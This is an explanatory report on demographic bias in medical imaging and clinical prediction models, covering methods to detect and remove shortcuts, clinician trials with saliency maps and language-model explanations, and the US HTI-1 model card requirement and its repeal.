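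Images and text are harder still. A tumor can appear almost anywhere in a scan, so a curve for each pixel would mean very little. Similarly, the meaning of a word in a hospital note depends on the words around it. Rudin includes an example from computer vision, so readable image models are possible. But the imaging models that researchers have audited for bias are mostly neural networks, which developers can't correct by redrawing a curve.

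### Finding out whether an attribute causes the gap

Before developers remove information about age or race from a neural network, they should check that the network's use of it causes the gap. Brown and colleagues designed a test for this. They train many versions of a model that contain different amounts of information about an attribute, then measure whether the versions with more information are less fair. For age, the shared layers of the network train on

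L = L_disease + λL_age,

where each L is a prediction error. A positive λ makes the network represent age more strongly, and a negative λ makes age harder to recover. The researchers used 25 values of λ and trained five models with each. They measured unfairness by how much sensitivity and the false-positive rate changed with age.

Researchers tried the test on models that detect fluid around the lungs, using the ChestX-ray14 dataset. To check that the test worked, they also strengthened or weakened the link between age and disease by removing some training images.

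| Training data | Age difference between patients with and without fluid | AUC of the ordinary model | Correlation between age information and unfairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.1 years | 0.882 | 0.22 |
| Biased | 11.2 years | 0.901 | 0.67 |
| Balanced | About zero | 0.883 | −0.12 (not significant) |

The amount of age information in a model didn't indicate how unfair the model was. When age could be predicted from a model to within about nine years, the model's performance changed by an average of 1.6% per decade of age if it was trained on the balanced data and 47% if it was trained on the biased data.

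Balancing the data made the models fairer without lowering their AUC. With the biased data, a negative λ only halved the unfairness, and it slightly reduced the AUC. So developers who can balance their data should probably try that first.

The researchers also tested a model that detects enlarged hearts and found that versions with more information about race were less fair. Some versions were fairer than the original and just as accurate.

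A skin-disease model was much worse at recognizing acne in older people, and patients with acne were on average 18.6 years younger than the other patients. In this case, however, varying the amount of age information had no significant effect on fairness, so Brown and colleagues concluded that a shortcut was probably not the main cause of the model's worse performance. A developer with this result might do better to collect more images of older patients with acne. The distinction is not very sharp, though, because the correlation for acne was 0.18, only slightly below the 0.22 that counted as evidence of a shortcut in the original X-ray data.

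The test requires training dozens of models and knowing each patient's age or race. In practice, only a product's developer could run it.

### Removing demographic shortcuts

In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues studied whether corrections still work at new hospitals. They trained 3,456 models on X-rays from Boston, covering four diagnoses and four attributes: age, sex, race, and sex and race combined. They compared ordinary training with several corrections, including Group DRO, resampling the data to balance the groups, and adversarial training, which works like a negative λ in the previous test.

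The corrections worked well when the researchers tested the models on other patients from the same source. With ordinary training, the share of enlarged hearts that the models missed differed by 20 percentage points between patients aged 18–40 and those aged 80–100. Group DRO and adversarial training could close this gap while keeping a similar AUC. But calibration worsened in some cases. Among models that predicted whether an X-ray showed no disease, those with smaller gaps in error rates between age groups tended to have larger gaps in calibration (a correlation of −0.85).

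The researchers then tested the models on five other collections, from California, Maryland, Spain and Vietnam. Models that were more accurate in Boston were generally more accurate elsewhere, but fairness was much less consistent. In five of 16 combinations of diagnosis and attribute, models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. In three more, fairness in Boston had a positive but weak correlation with fairness elsewhere.

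A model trained in California at first wrongly called sick men and sick women healthy at almost the same rate. On the Boston X-rays, this error rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men, leaving a new gap of 3.2 points.

Developers usually have to choose a model before they have data from the next hospital. Across 42 combinations of collection, diagnosis and attribute, choosing the model with the least demographic information led to smaller gaps elsewhere than choosing the model with the smallest gap in Boston. Adversarial training also did better than the other methods. The paper reports extremely small p-values for these comparisons, but they seem to come from resampling the same 42 results 1,000 times, so the advantage is probably less certain than p-values that small would normally indicate.

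This finding doesn't necessarily conflict with the X-ray study in which subtracting information about race from a model's internal activity didn't narrow the gap between racial groups. That study edited the output of a network that had finished training, while adversarial training changes what the network learns. Subtraction also left some demographic information behind, both in that study and in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (2026).

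*Are demographically invariant models and representations in medical imaging fair?* (2023) argues that removing demographic information is likely to harm some aspect of performance for every group without guaranteeing equal treatment. It suggests preventing demographic shortcuts with methods like the one by Brown and colleagues. The Boston results give more reason to try removal than this argument suggests, but they also show why developers need to check each group afterwards.

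### Corrections guided by explanations

The corrections tested in Boston require knowing which group each patient belongs to. Explanations could help when nobody has recorded the relevant attribute. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues, 2025) describes a process that starts by grouping similar explanations so that an expert can spot an unusual cluster, such as skin images where the model relies on a ruler. The researchers then find a direction in the model's activity that represents the ruler, use it to search for more images with rulers, and retrain or edit the model to ignore that direction.

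One version of the edit changes the model's activity only when an image seems to contain the artifact. The researchers tested it on models trained with artificial shortcuts. For images of the digestive tract, accuracy fell from 97% on clean images to 92% when they added a false timestamp to images from every class. For skin images, accuracy fell from 87% to 60% when they added a black circle like the edge of a microscope's view, so the model apparently still relied on the circle.

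Such edits can also remove useful information. Pahde and colleagues warn that a model may represent the colors that indicate a skin lesion together with natural variation in skin tone. Removing skin tone from the model could then make it worse at recognizing cancer.

A second approach, counterfactual knowledge distillation, adds counterfactual images to the training data. An expert first judges whether the disease itself has changed in each image. If only the tint has changed, the image keeps its original label, which teaches the model that tint doesn't matter. Nobody has to identify the shortcut in advance. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) reports that this method outperformed the alternatives on five datasets.

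Delzer and Bender compared these approaches with two that use group labels alone. The table shows their results for medical images. "Two-way" means that each hospital supplied mostly one diagnosis, as in the earlier example, while "one-way" means that only one diagnosis was linked to a hospital in this way. In the third dataset, of ovarian follicles, the shortcut was follicle size. Each figure is the average accuracy across the four combinations of diagnosis and shortcut.

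| Correction | Cancer, two-way link | Cancer, one-way link | Follicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 75.4% | 72.5% |
| Group labels: retrain the last layer on balanced data | 63.2% | 81.8% | 82.7% |
| Group labels: Group DRO | 72.6% | 81.0% | 79.2% |
| Explanations: remove the shortcut's direction | 72.1% | 81.5% | 76.6% |
| Explanations: penalize use of that direction | 81.3% | 75.1% | 79.8% |
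| Explanations: counterfactual images | 78.7% | 75.4% | 83.9% |

Methods guided by explanations performed best on two of the three medical datasets, and counterfactual images performed best on six of the nine datasets overall, which included faces and simple shapes. But two of the three explanation-guided methods brought no improvement on the cancer images with a one-way link.

The comparison also favors explanations in some ways. The two methods that use a direction also had the correct group labels, because they need to know which images contain the shortcut. When the researchers tried to get those labels by clustering explanations, they reported no results for four of the nine datasets, including one of the cancer sets. The "expert" in the counterfactual method was a model trained on balanced data, so this method had information that the others didn't. Bender also helped develop the counterfactual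 method.

Retraining the last layer was at a disadvantage on the cancer datasets, where it had only 32 balanced images each. On the follicle data, it had 372 and came within about a point of the best result. Explanations may therefore be most useful when examples without the shortcut are scarce. When developers have enough labeled examples, balancing them is much simpler and may work almost as well.

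Developers can also combine approaches. Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, trained models to detect fluid around the lungs from data in which a patient's sex could serve as a shortcut. They divided each model's activity into one part for the disease, z₁, and one for sex, z₂, and penalized any statistical dependence D between them:

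L = L_prediction + λD(z₁, z₂).

Across the datasets, the best models combined balanced data with a method for separating out the shortcut, and did better than models that used balancing alone.

### Cutoffs and leveling down

The simplest correction leaves the model unchanged and adjusts the cutoff, the score at which it flags a patient. If a model catches 90% of sick men and 80% of sick women, a lower cutoff for women will catch more sick women but also cause more false alarms. Choosing the cutoff requires only test results for each group, so interpretability adds little. The AUC for women stays the same, because the model still ranks them in the same order. The hospital also has to use each patient's sex in the decision, and if a man and a woman have the same score, one may be flagged and the other not.

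There is another way to close the gap:

| | Sick men caught | Sick women caught | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before correction | 90% | 80% | 10 points |
| Better detection in women | 90% | 88% | 2 points |
| Worse detection in men | 80% | 80% | 0 points |

Someone who looked only at the gap would choose the last option, which misses ten more of every 100 sick men and helps no women. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) calls this leveling down: making a better-served group worse off solely to reduce a disparity. It objects that the harm is avoidable and doesn't directly benefit the worse-served group.

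Developers can level down without intending to, because when a training method rewards small gaps, worsening one group's results may be easier than improving another's. Yang, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that enforcing equal error rates often has this effect. Group DRO gives developers some protection, because worsening the better-served group's results doesn't improve the model's score under that method.

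Some corrections help one group at another's expense without leveling down. A care-management program has limited places, so giving one to a sicker Black patient may take it from a healthier White patient, but the place goes to the patient who needs it more. Correct diagnoses aren't limited in this way, since diagnosing one patient correctly doesn't prevent another from being diagnosed correctly.

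### Checking a repaired model

1. Compare each group's sensitivity and false-positive rate before and after the repair, with margins of error. If the gap closed because one group's results got worse, find out whether anyone benefited.
2. Check calibration in each group, since equalizing error rates can make it worse.
3. Use test patients who played no part in the repair, and include enough from the smallest groups. Delzer and Bender had only two validation images for each rare combination in their cancer data. The uncorrected model with the two-way link was right for 99% of the validation images, but for only 55.3% of a balanced test set.
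4. If the problem was a shortcut, add it to some images and remove it from others. The diagnosis should stay the same.
5. Test groups and diseases that the repair wasn't meant to affect, because an edit may have removed information that the model needs for them.
6. If the label was wrong or treatment had changed the outcomes, don't rely on accuracy in the old records. A pneumonia model with a corrected asthma term would probably look less accurate on them, so the check needs a better label or new clinical evidence.
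7. Repeat the subgroup tests at every new hospital and keep monitoring the results, along with what happens to patients.

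## Whether clinicians shown explanations catch biased models

A repaired model may still be biased, and hospitals use models whose biases nobody has found. Clinicians then have the last chance to stop a bad prediction from harming a patient. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes FDA guidance that developers should make a model's logic as transparent as possible so that clinicians can review it. This assumes that clinicians who see an explanation will notice when the logic is bad.

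### The respiratory failure trial

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested that assumption on 457 physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, with symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, they judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) was a cause.

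Each clinician assessed two patients without AI, to establish their baseline accuracy, and six with it. A standard model made the predictions for three of those six, and a deliberately biased model made them for the other three. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see explanations with the predictions and 231 to see the predictions alone.

According to Syfrah's copy of the trial's registry record, each clinician encountered one of three biases. The biased model always gave a high pneumonia score to patients aged 80 or over, a high heart failure score to patients with a body mass index of 30 or more, or a high COPD score when the X-ray had been through a particular filter. It gave the standard scores for the other two diagnoses. If a score was above 50 out of 100, clinicians in the explanation group also saw a Grad-CAM saliency map over the X-ray.

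Without AI, clinicians were right 73.0% of the time (95% confidence interval 68.3% to 77.8%). The table shows the change from that baseline in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Model | Prediction alone | Prediction with saliency map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

The biased model worsened clinicians' performance much more than the standard model improved it. The maps reduced this harm by 2.3 points, which was not statistically significant (−2.7 to 7.2). The interval includes a benefit of 7 points, so the trial doesn't rule out that the maps were useful. But the maps also added 1.5 points with the standard model, so there is little sign that they helped clinicians tell a biased model from a sound one.

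The Hospitalist reports that most of the loss came from a fall in specificity, which means clinicians diagnosed conditions the patients didn't have. All three biases pushed toward this kind of overdiagnosis. A model that missed heart failure in women would have given them low scores, and clinicians would have seen no map for that diagnosis. The trial therefore didn't test whether explanations help with underdiagnosis, the problem that Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found in chest X-ray models.

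### Why the maps didn't alert clinicians

The maps for the pneumonia bias highlighted bones instead of lungs, because low bone density is a sign of age. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team thought such maps were obvious and had expected clinicians to notice them and disregard the predictions.

Clinicians likely missed the bias in part because a map shows only a location. To catch the bias, a clinician had to notice that the bright area was outside the lungs, work out that bones can reveal age, and conclude that the model was using age in place of signs of pneumonia. Jabbour told the University of Michigan that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it communicates. Many participants also had no reason to suspect bias. AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that 66.7% didn't know that AI could be systematically biased by patient demographics.

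A saliency map that highlights an unexpected area is also weak evidence of a problem, because Chapagai and colleagues found that these maps often miss the abnormality. A clinician who rejected every prediction with a misplaced highlight would reject many correct ones.

The trial was a web survey, so the clinicians couldn't examine anyone or order another test, and their mistakes harmed no patients. They might do better or worse at work. In an editorial quoted by AuntMinnie, Rohan Khera and colleagues warn that time pressure would probably make such errors more common. But someone who used the pneumonia model for months might notice that it gave every patient over 80 a high score, which would be hard to learn from three cases. The participants were also fairly young, with a median age of 34, and specialists who read X-rays all day might have learned more from the maps.

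### Other studies of explanations in medical imaging

Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. They rated only eight as having a low risk of statistical bias, meaning distortion of the results by the study's design, with 13 at moderate risk and 31 at high risk. These ratings add up to 52, so the counts contain a small error. Most of the studies were small, with 33 involving ten or fewer clinicians.

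Explanations improved understanding in 25 of the 33 studies that measured it directly, trust in 24 of 33, and decisions in 23 of 34. The results on safety were less favorable. Only six studies directly tested whether explanations stop clinicians from accepting wrong predictions. Two found that explanations helped, two found that they did harm, one found no effect, and one had mixed results.

Even the figure for decisions is probably too high, because some studies compared AI plus an explanation with no AI. One of the review's examples of a positive effect is *Evaluating the Clinical Utility of Artificial Intelligence Assistance and its Explanation*, by Jin, Fatehi and colleagues, in which 35 neurosurgeons, most of them still in training, graded brain tumors from 25 MRI scans. For each scan, the doctors gave their own answer, saw the model's prediction and answered again, then saw a saliency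 map and answered a third time.

The doctors averaged 82.5% accuracy alone, 87.7% with the model's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and the map. The prediction improved accuracy significantly (p = 0.002), but adding the map did not (p = 0.35). The model alone scored 88.0%, and the doctors improved mainly by moving toward its answers. If the maps had helped the doctors spot the model's mistakes, they should have clearly outperformed the model.

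Jin and colleagues attribute this result to the lack of clinical reasons in the maps, which highlighted a region without describing what was wrong with it. Poor fidelity doesn't easily explain the result, because the team had tested 16 explanation methods and picked the one that best matched the model's behavior. The doctors' ratings of the maps also weren't a dependable guide to the model's errors. In the paper's examples, doctors rated the map for one correct prediction 3.1 out of 10 and the map for one incorrect prediction 4.1.

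Evidence from clinical practice is scarce and inconsistent. Ud Din and colleagues describe a study in which 45 emergency physicians read chest X-rays for COVID-19 with a model's predictions and Grad-CAM maps. The model was accurate, but the physicians didn't change their diagnoses. Another study, at three centers, found a significant improvement. The review found almost no measurement of patient outcomes.

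### Do explanations make over-reliance worse?

Over-reliance on AI, which means accepting its advice when the advice is wrong, can be severe even among specialists. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced radiologists' share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8%, and very experienced radiologists' share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

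Counting how often doctors agree with a wrong prediction overstates how often AI causes their errors, because they may have made the same mistake without it. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists' diagnoses matched a wrong prediction 93 times. In 81 of those cases, their diagnosis without AI was also wrong, so only 12 diagnoses changed from right to wrong with AI.

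Some studies in the imaging review suggest that explanations increase over-reliance. In one study of 28 clinicians, breast cancer diagnoses became less accurate as the explanations became more detailed. In another, explanations made six clinicians more confident in the model's predictions, whether the predictions were right or wrong. The review also cites a study in which clinicians followed 86% of predictions in every explanation format, but every group saw an explanation, so the study can't show whether the explanations caused the agreement.

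In the largest experiment that the review discusses, which covered 2,760 decisions by 92 radiologists, heatmaps didn't reduce over-reliance on AI, with or without added numerical details. The researchers had designed the explanations by hand, so the heatmaps didn't help even without their usual technical faults. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* may show part of the reason. Physicians received AI advice while treating six simulated sepsis patients, and according to Ud Din and colleagues, they paid no more attention to the explanations when the advice was unsafe.

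Wysocki, Davies and colleagues (2023), however, report in *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals* that explanations reduced over-reliance on a model overall, although they made it worse for some participants by confirming what they already believed. The study asked 23 health professionals whether to admit cancer patients with COVID-19, first in five cases with only the model's score, then in five with SHAP values and a plot of earlier patients as well. Each set contained only one case built to make the model wrong, and the two cases were different, so an easier case could account for the improvement.

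The more promising designs make clinicians compare evidence. One study in the imaging review showed 16 doctors similar past cases instead of a heatmap, and their accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%. Another gave ten doctors arguments for and against a diagnosis, which improved their accuracy and matched their trust more closely to the model's reliability. The review counts only these two studies as positive for safety. Both are small, and their designs still need testing on a model biased against a particular group.

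Developers who choose explanations based on clinicians' preferences could easily pick the wrong ones. Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026), in *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, surveyed 39 nurses and physicians and found that scores for each input, similar to SHAP values, raised trust and self-reported understanding the most. All five patients in the survey were realistic high-risk cases that the model had labeled correctly. Greater trust was reasonable in those cases, but the scores would also raise trust in a biased model.

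### Explanations written by language models

Unlike the neurosurgeons' maps, a language model can give clinical reasons in words, but those reasons can be just as persuasive when the answer is wrong. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites work by Umerenkov and colleagues in which written explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though they contained a nontrivial number of errors. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, suggestions from language models helped less experienced physicians, but biased responses removed much of the benefit, and adding the model's step-by-step reasoning didn't restore it.

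Citations might seem safer because a doctor can check them. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) gave 46 physicians dermatology questions, then showed them a language model's answers and their sources. The physicians judged whether the sources supported the model's answers and could change their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

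In 48 cases, the physician's initial answer was right and the model's was wrong. When the physician thought none of the sources supported the model's answer, they kept their own in 23 of 25 cases (92%). When they thought at least one did, they kept it in only 8 of 23 (35%). The researchers didn't assign the citations at random, so some of this gap may exist because the wrong answers that seemed supported were more plausible to begin with.

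It would be hard to train physicians not to trust supported answers, because trusting them is usually sensible. The model was right on 92.9% of the questions where most raters found a supportive source, and on 65.8% of the others. The study didn't examine errors by patient group. But if the medical literature underestimates a disease in some group, a biased answer could come with accurate citations.

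### Warnings and descriptive advice

A hospital could instead tell clinicians directly which patients a model serves badly. Jabbour's participants failed to infer from the maps that the pneumonia score was unreliable for patients over 80, but they would have learned this from a note. The biased model gave all of these patients a high score, so the score could not help clinicians tell which of them had pneumonia. Clinicians who ignored it should have returned to roughly their baseline accuracy, recovering most of the 11.3 points.

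The trial didn't test such a warning, and vaguer ones may not work. In the dog-breed experiment by Adebayo and colleagues, a general warning alone didn't lower ratings of the faulty model. A specific warning requires someone to have already found the bias, probably with a subgroup test, and the developer should then fix the model if possible. Clinicians might also dismiss correct predictions for the group named in the warning.

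Another option is to change how the advice is worded. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022) gave 438 clinicians and 516 non-clinicians summaries of eight calls to a fictional crisis hotline. Each call was about a man in a mental health emergency, and the researchers randomly varied his race and religion. Participants had to send medical help, or call the police if they thought he might become violent.

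Some participants received advice from a language model that the researchers had trained to suggest calling the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. The advice was either a recommendation to call the police or a flag for risk of violence. The table shows the clinicians' odds of calling the police for one group divided by their odds for the other, with 95% confidence intervals. A value of 1 means equal treatment.

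| Advice | African-American men compared with White men | Muslim men compared with men of unstated religion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.84 (0.60–1.17) | 0.85 (0.60–1.20) |
| Biased recommendation | 1.54 (1.06–2.25) | 1.49 (1.01–2.21) |
| Biased flag | 1.12 (0.76–1.65) | 0.79 (0.53–1.18) |

If clinicians called the police for 30% of White men, an odds ratio of 1.54 would mean they called the police for about 40% of African-American men in the same situation. The clinicians showed no bias until a model gave them biased recommendations, and people without medical training responded similarly. When the model gave flags instead of recommendations, neither group showed a significant bias.

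The two intervals for race overlap so much that the difference between a recommendation and a flag could be due to chance. The evidence is clearer that clinicians followed the biased model more closely when it made recommendations. A recommendation to call the police multiplied their odds of doing so by 2.82, while a flag had no detectable effect (odds ratio 0.87). Adam and colleagues acknowledge that stating each man's race outright in the summaries may have made participants more wary.

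Flags also make good advice less influential. When the model was unbiased, a recommendation multiplied the odds of calling the police by 2.74, while a flag multiplied them by only 1.57. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) found something similar in emergency medicine, where AI that only summarized patient information didn't make decisions significantly more accurate than they were without AI.

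Physicians did best with direct recommendations in a more recent experiment. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, gave 228 critical care physicians six difficult cases, with advice from a model that often did badly on them. Physicians who saw a single recommended treatment chose an optimal one 56.3% of the time, compared with 47.9% for those who saw several options to consider and 42.9% for those who saw options to avoid. Only the difference between the highest and lowest figures was statistically significant, and no format differed significantly from the 47.1% physicians achieved without AI.

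Only 31.8% of the recommendations were optimal, so the physicians corrected a lot of bad advice. They often did this by choosing a treatment close to the recommended one, such as a slightly different amount of fluid. The hotline participants couldn't make small adjustments because they could only call the police or send medical help. This may explain why a direct recommendation did more harm in that experiment. The sepsis experiment didn't test advice that was worse for one group of patients than another, and a physician who sees one case at a time has little chance of noticing that pattern.

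## Whether mandatory disclosure reduces harm

A hospital committee deciding whether to buy a model is more likely than a single physician to notice that the model fails some groups more than others, if the committee has the relevant facts. Since January 2025, US regulations have required developers to supply such facts about many predictive tools. The requirement ends on December 28, 2026, because the agency that issued it decided it was a burden with no demonstrated benefit.

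This short-lived rule is probably the closest thing to a real-world test of mandatory disclosure in medical AI. For it to reduce harm, developers had to disclose the facts, hospitals had to act on them, and patients had to do better as a result. There is less evidence for each of these steps than for the one before it.

### What developers had to show

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), runs a certification program for health-record software. The program is voluntary, but more than 96% of hospitals and 78% of office-based physicians use certified software, according to Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

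ONC finalized the HTI-1 rule in late 2023. The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) describes it as the first federal transparency requirement for predictive AI in certified health records. It applied to decision-support tools, such as sepsis alerts, that learn relationships from example data. Healthcare Finance News' *HHS finalizes interoperability, algorithm transparency final rule* reported that ONC wanted users to be able to judge whether an algorithm was fair, appropriate, valid, effective and safe.

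For each tool, the software had to show a model card of 31 facts. Some, such as who paid for the tool, have little to do with bias between patient groups. The table lists the facts that matter most for a bias check.

| What the software had to show | What a reader could learn from it |
|---|---|
| What the tool's output represents | Whether the label is a poor stand-in for medical need |
| Which patients the tool is for, and where its use is risky | Whether the hospital's own patients fall outside its intended use |
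| Who was included in the training data, and how well they represent different groups | Whether some group is scarce or missing |
| Whether the inputs include race, sex, age, language or similar characteristics | Whether the tool uses these characteristics directly |
| How relevant the training data are to the place of use | Whether the tool might do badly at a different kind of hospital |
| How the developer tried to make the tool fair | Whether anyone considered bias during development |
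| Fairness results on the developer's data and on outside data | How large any known gaps are |
| How often the developer checks fairness and corrects problems | Whether anyone would notice a gap that appeared later |

The first row would have exposed the main flaw in the care-management algorithm, which was that it predicted cost. Nothing in the list would reveal a shortcut the developers hadn't noticed.

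The regulation also had large gaps. Developers could mark certain facts as unavailable, including the results of outside tests, so a tool could meet the requirement without anyone having checked its fairness at another hospital. The duty to fill in the card covered only tools that came with the record software. If a hospital added a tool from another company, the software had to have a place for the same facts, but that company didn't have to supply them.

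### Incomplete reports from certified developers

HTI-1 also required developers to analyze and reduce the risks of their tools, and to publish a summary of how they did this. *Electronic Health Record Developer Adherence to Federal AI Risk Transparency Requirements* examined these public reports for 35 developers. The reports were supposed to cover risk analysis, risk reduction, governance and eight other attributes. The regulation requires a risk analysis to cover eight characteristics, including fairness.

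The study found that reporting was inconsistent and often incomplete, and that developers varied a lot in how much detail they gave. Yet all 35 were certified as meeting the requirements. The study recommends a standard format and more rigorous review.

This is only indirect evidence about the 31 facts, which developers had to show to their customers but not to the public. A developer with a vague public report might have given hospitals a detailed card. But if certifiers accepted incomplete reports that anyone could read, they seem unlikely to have been much stricter about cards that few outsiders would see.

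The study also affects how to interpret what happened afterwards. If many hospitals received cards with little in them, disclosure was weakly enforced, and the rule's results are weaker evidence of what full disclosure would achieve. Similarly, a drug trial is weaker evidence of what a drug can do if half the patients don't take their pills.

### Why ONC ended the requirement

In December 2025, less than a year after the requirement took effect, ONC proposed a rule called HTI-5 that would remove it (Federal Register, 2025). ONC said developers had told it that most clinicians lacked the time or technical background to use the information. It also said it had no public evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had accessed, recorded or modified any of the information, or that the requirement had led a hospital to drop a poor algorithm or test one on local data.

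Its second reason was that the expected savings hadn't appeared. When ONC adopted HTI-1, it estimated that more transparency would lead hospitals to choose more accurate tools, and that better sepsis detection alone could save up to $3 billion over ten years. By late 2025, it had found no research showing that the requirement had improved how hospitals evaluated or used AI.

ONC also agreed with developers that the rule was uneven, because technology companies that sold similar AI without seeking certification didn't have to follow it. It also argued that the burden held back innovation. President Trump had revoked the executive orders on equity and AI safety that ONC cited when it adopted HTI-1, and had ordered agencies to remove barriers to AI development.

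The final rule, released on October 26, 2026, removes both the 31 facts and the risk-management duties. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), ONC again argued that clinicians rarely opened the cards during care and that compliance costs discouraged investment. ONC also argued that algorithm safety is a matter for the FDA and the federal nondiscrimination rule.

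HHS expects HTI-5 to save $1.55 billion, the present value of saving about $108 million a year forever. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, reports that this figure covers the whole rule, which removes 14 of the program's 60 certification criteria and revises seven, so it doesn't isolate the cost of the model cards.

Some of ONC's reasons are stronger than others. The complaint about uneven treatment is fair, but it supports extending the requirement to other companies as much as it supports abolishing it. ONC replies that it has no authority over those companies. The claim that clinicians lack time for model cards is believable, since even explanations placed directly in front of clinicians did little to help them catch a biased model. But ONC's source for this claim was an April 2025 letter from the trade association of record-software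 developers, who had to pay for the cards. The association wrote the letter less than four months after the requirement began.

### Who reads a model card

Nonalgorithmic reports that most public comments on the proposal opposed removing the cards. Some commenters argued that clinicians had never been the main readers, and that the cards mattered more to the people who govern, buy and monitor a hospital's software. The regulation fits this view fairly well, because it required access for only a limited set of identified users.

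The California Department of Justice (2026) made the most detailed case for keeping the cards. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, had opened an inquiry in August 2022 into how hospitals deal with racial and ethnic bias in commercial decision tools. Many hospitals reported relying on sellers' assurances that their products were unbiased. Hospitals generally knew little about how sellers had built their models, because the sellers treated the details as proprietary. Some had removed race from the data but didn't report checking whether this affected bias.

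These findings show that hospitals needed information, but not that they used it once they had it. The inquiry began more than two years before developers had to provide the cards. Bonta also wrote in the letter that providers had told investigators that clear information from developers was important, but this too shows only that they wanted it.

The same is true of a survey the letter cites from the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems, technology companies and others. About 90% of more than 150 respondents rated AI transparency as important, but all the respondents belonged to an organization that promotes responsible AI, and some worked for technology companies. The coalition also introduced its own model card in 36 health systems, including Kaiser Permanente, which is a better sign of practical interest. *Appendix C — ONC HTI-1* reports that the federal requirement led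 several major academic medical centers to adopt the format too. But adopting the form doesn't show that a hospital has rejected any product because of it.

Many hospitals weren't checking for bias themselves before the rule took effect. *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong et al., 2025) analyzed a 2023 national survey. About 65% of hospitals used predictive models, and most of those got models from the company that supplied their record software. Among hospitals with models, 61% had tested them for accuracy on their own patients, but only 44% had tested them for bias. Hospitals with higher operating margins were more likely to run local tests. To show that the cards made a difference, researchers would need evidence that they made such checks more common or more effective, and nobody seems to have published a study of this.

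ONC gave too much weight to the lack of public evidence that model cards were used. HTI-1 didn't require hospitals to report who opened a card or what they did next. A purchasing committee that rejected a product because of the training data described in its card would have had no reason to publish that decision, so ONC might not have heard about such decisions even if there had been hundreds.

The argument can be put in numbers. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that the cards are useful, and that if they are, there was a 10% chance of published evidence within the first year. If the cards are useless, there would be none. After a year without evidence, the chance that the cards are useful is

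(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 47%.

The missing evidence should barely change this person's mind. A careful study of many hospitals that found unopened cards would matter much more.

There is still good reason to doubt that disclosure leads to action. A card stating that a tool predicts cost would help a committee only if one of its members understood why predicting cost was a problem. People in the care-management industry had considered it normal.

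### Whether patients did better

There is no good evidence on whether mandatory disclosure affects patients' health. ONC's $3 billion estimate was a forecast about more accurate sepsis detection, not smaller gaps between groups. No published study seems to have measured whether HTI-1 reduced misdiagnosis or made access to care fairer.

Such a study would be difficult. Nearly all hospitals use certified software, and the requirement applied to all of it from the same date, so there is no obvious comparison group. A researcher could compare patients before and after January 2025, but hospitals were also changing their AI tools, staff and treatments during that time.

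The average effect could also be tiny even if the cards were worthwhile. Suppose half the cards are complete, hospitals read 40% of the complete ones, and reading a card leads to a better tool 10% of the time. Hospitals would then replace

0.5 × 0.4 × 0.1 = 2%

of their tools. If each replacement raised sensitivity for the worst-served group from 70% to 80%, average sensitivity for that group across all tools would rise by only 0.2 points. For the margin of error on a before-and-after comparison to be that small, researchers would need about 400,000 sick patients from the group in each period. Yet at the hospitals that switched, ten more of every 100 sick patients in the group would get a correct warning. These numbers are invented, but they show why a national study could easily miss a real benefit.

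In a smaller study, researchers could give purchasing committees the same products, some of them biased, and randomly choose which committees also receive model cards. This would show whether the cards change purchasing decisions, but not whether those decisions help patients. After December 28, researchers could also compare hospitals that keep demanding this information with those that don't. But hospitals that demand it probably differ in other ways, such as how carefully they monitor their tools.

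Disclosure may also cause harm. New York began publishing death rates for heart bypass surgery in the early 1990s. In *Racial Profiling*, Werner, Asch and Polsky (2005) found that the gap in bypass surgery rates between White patients and Black and Hispanic patients then widened. Surgeons may have avoided patients they thought would worsen their results. The comparison is loose because a model card doesn't rate doctors. But a developer that must report results by group might have a similar incentive to leave a group out of its tests or to declare the tool unsuitable for that group.

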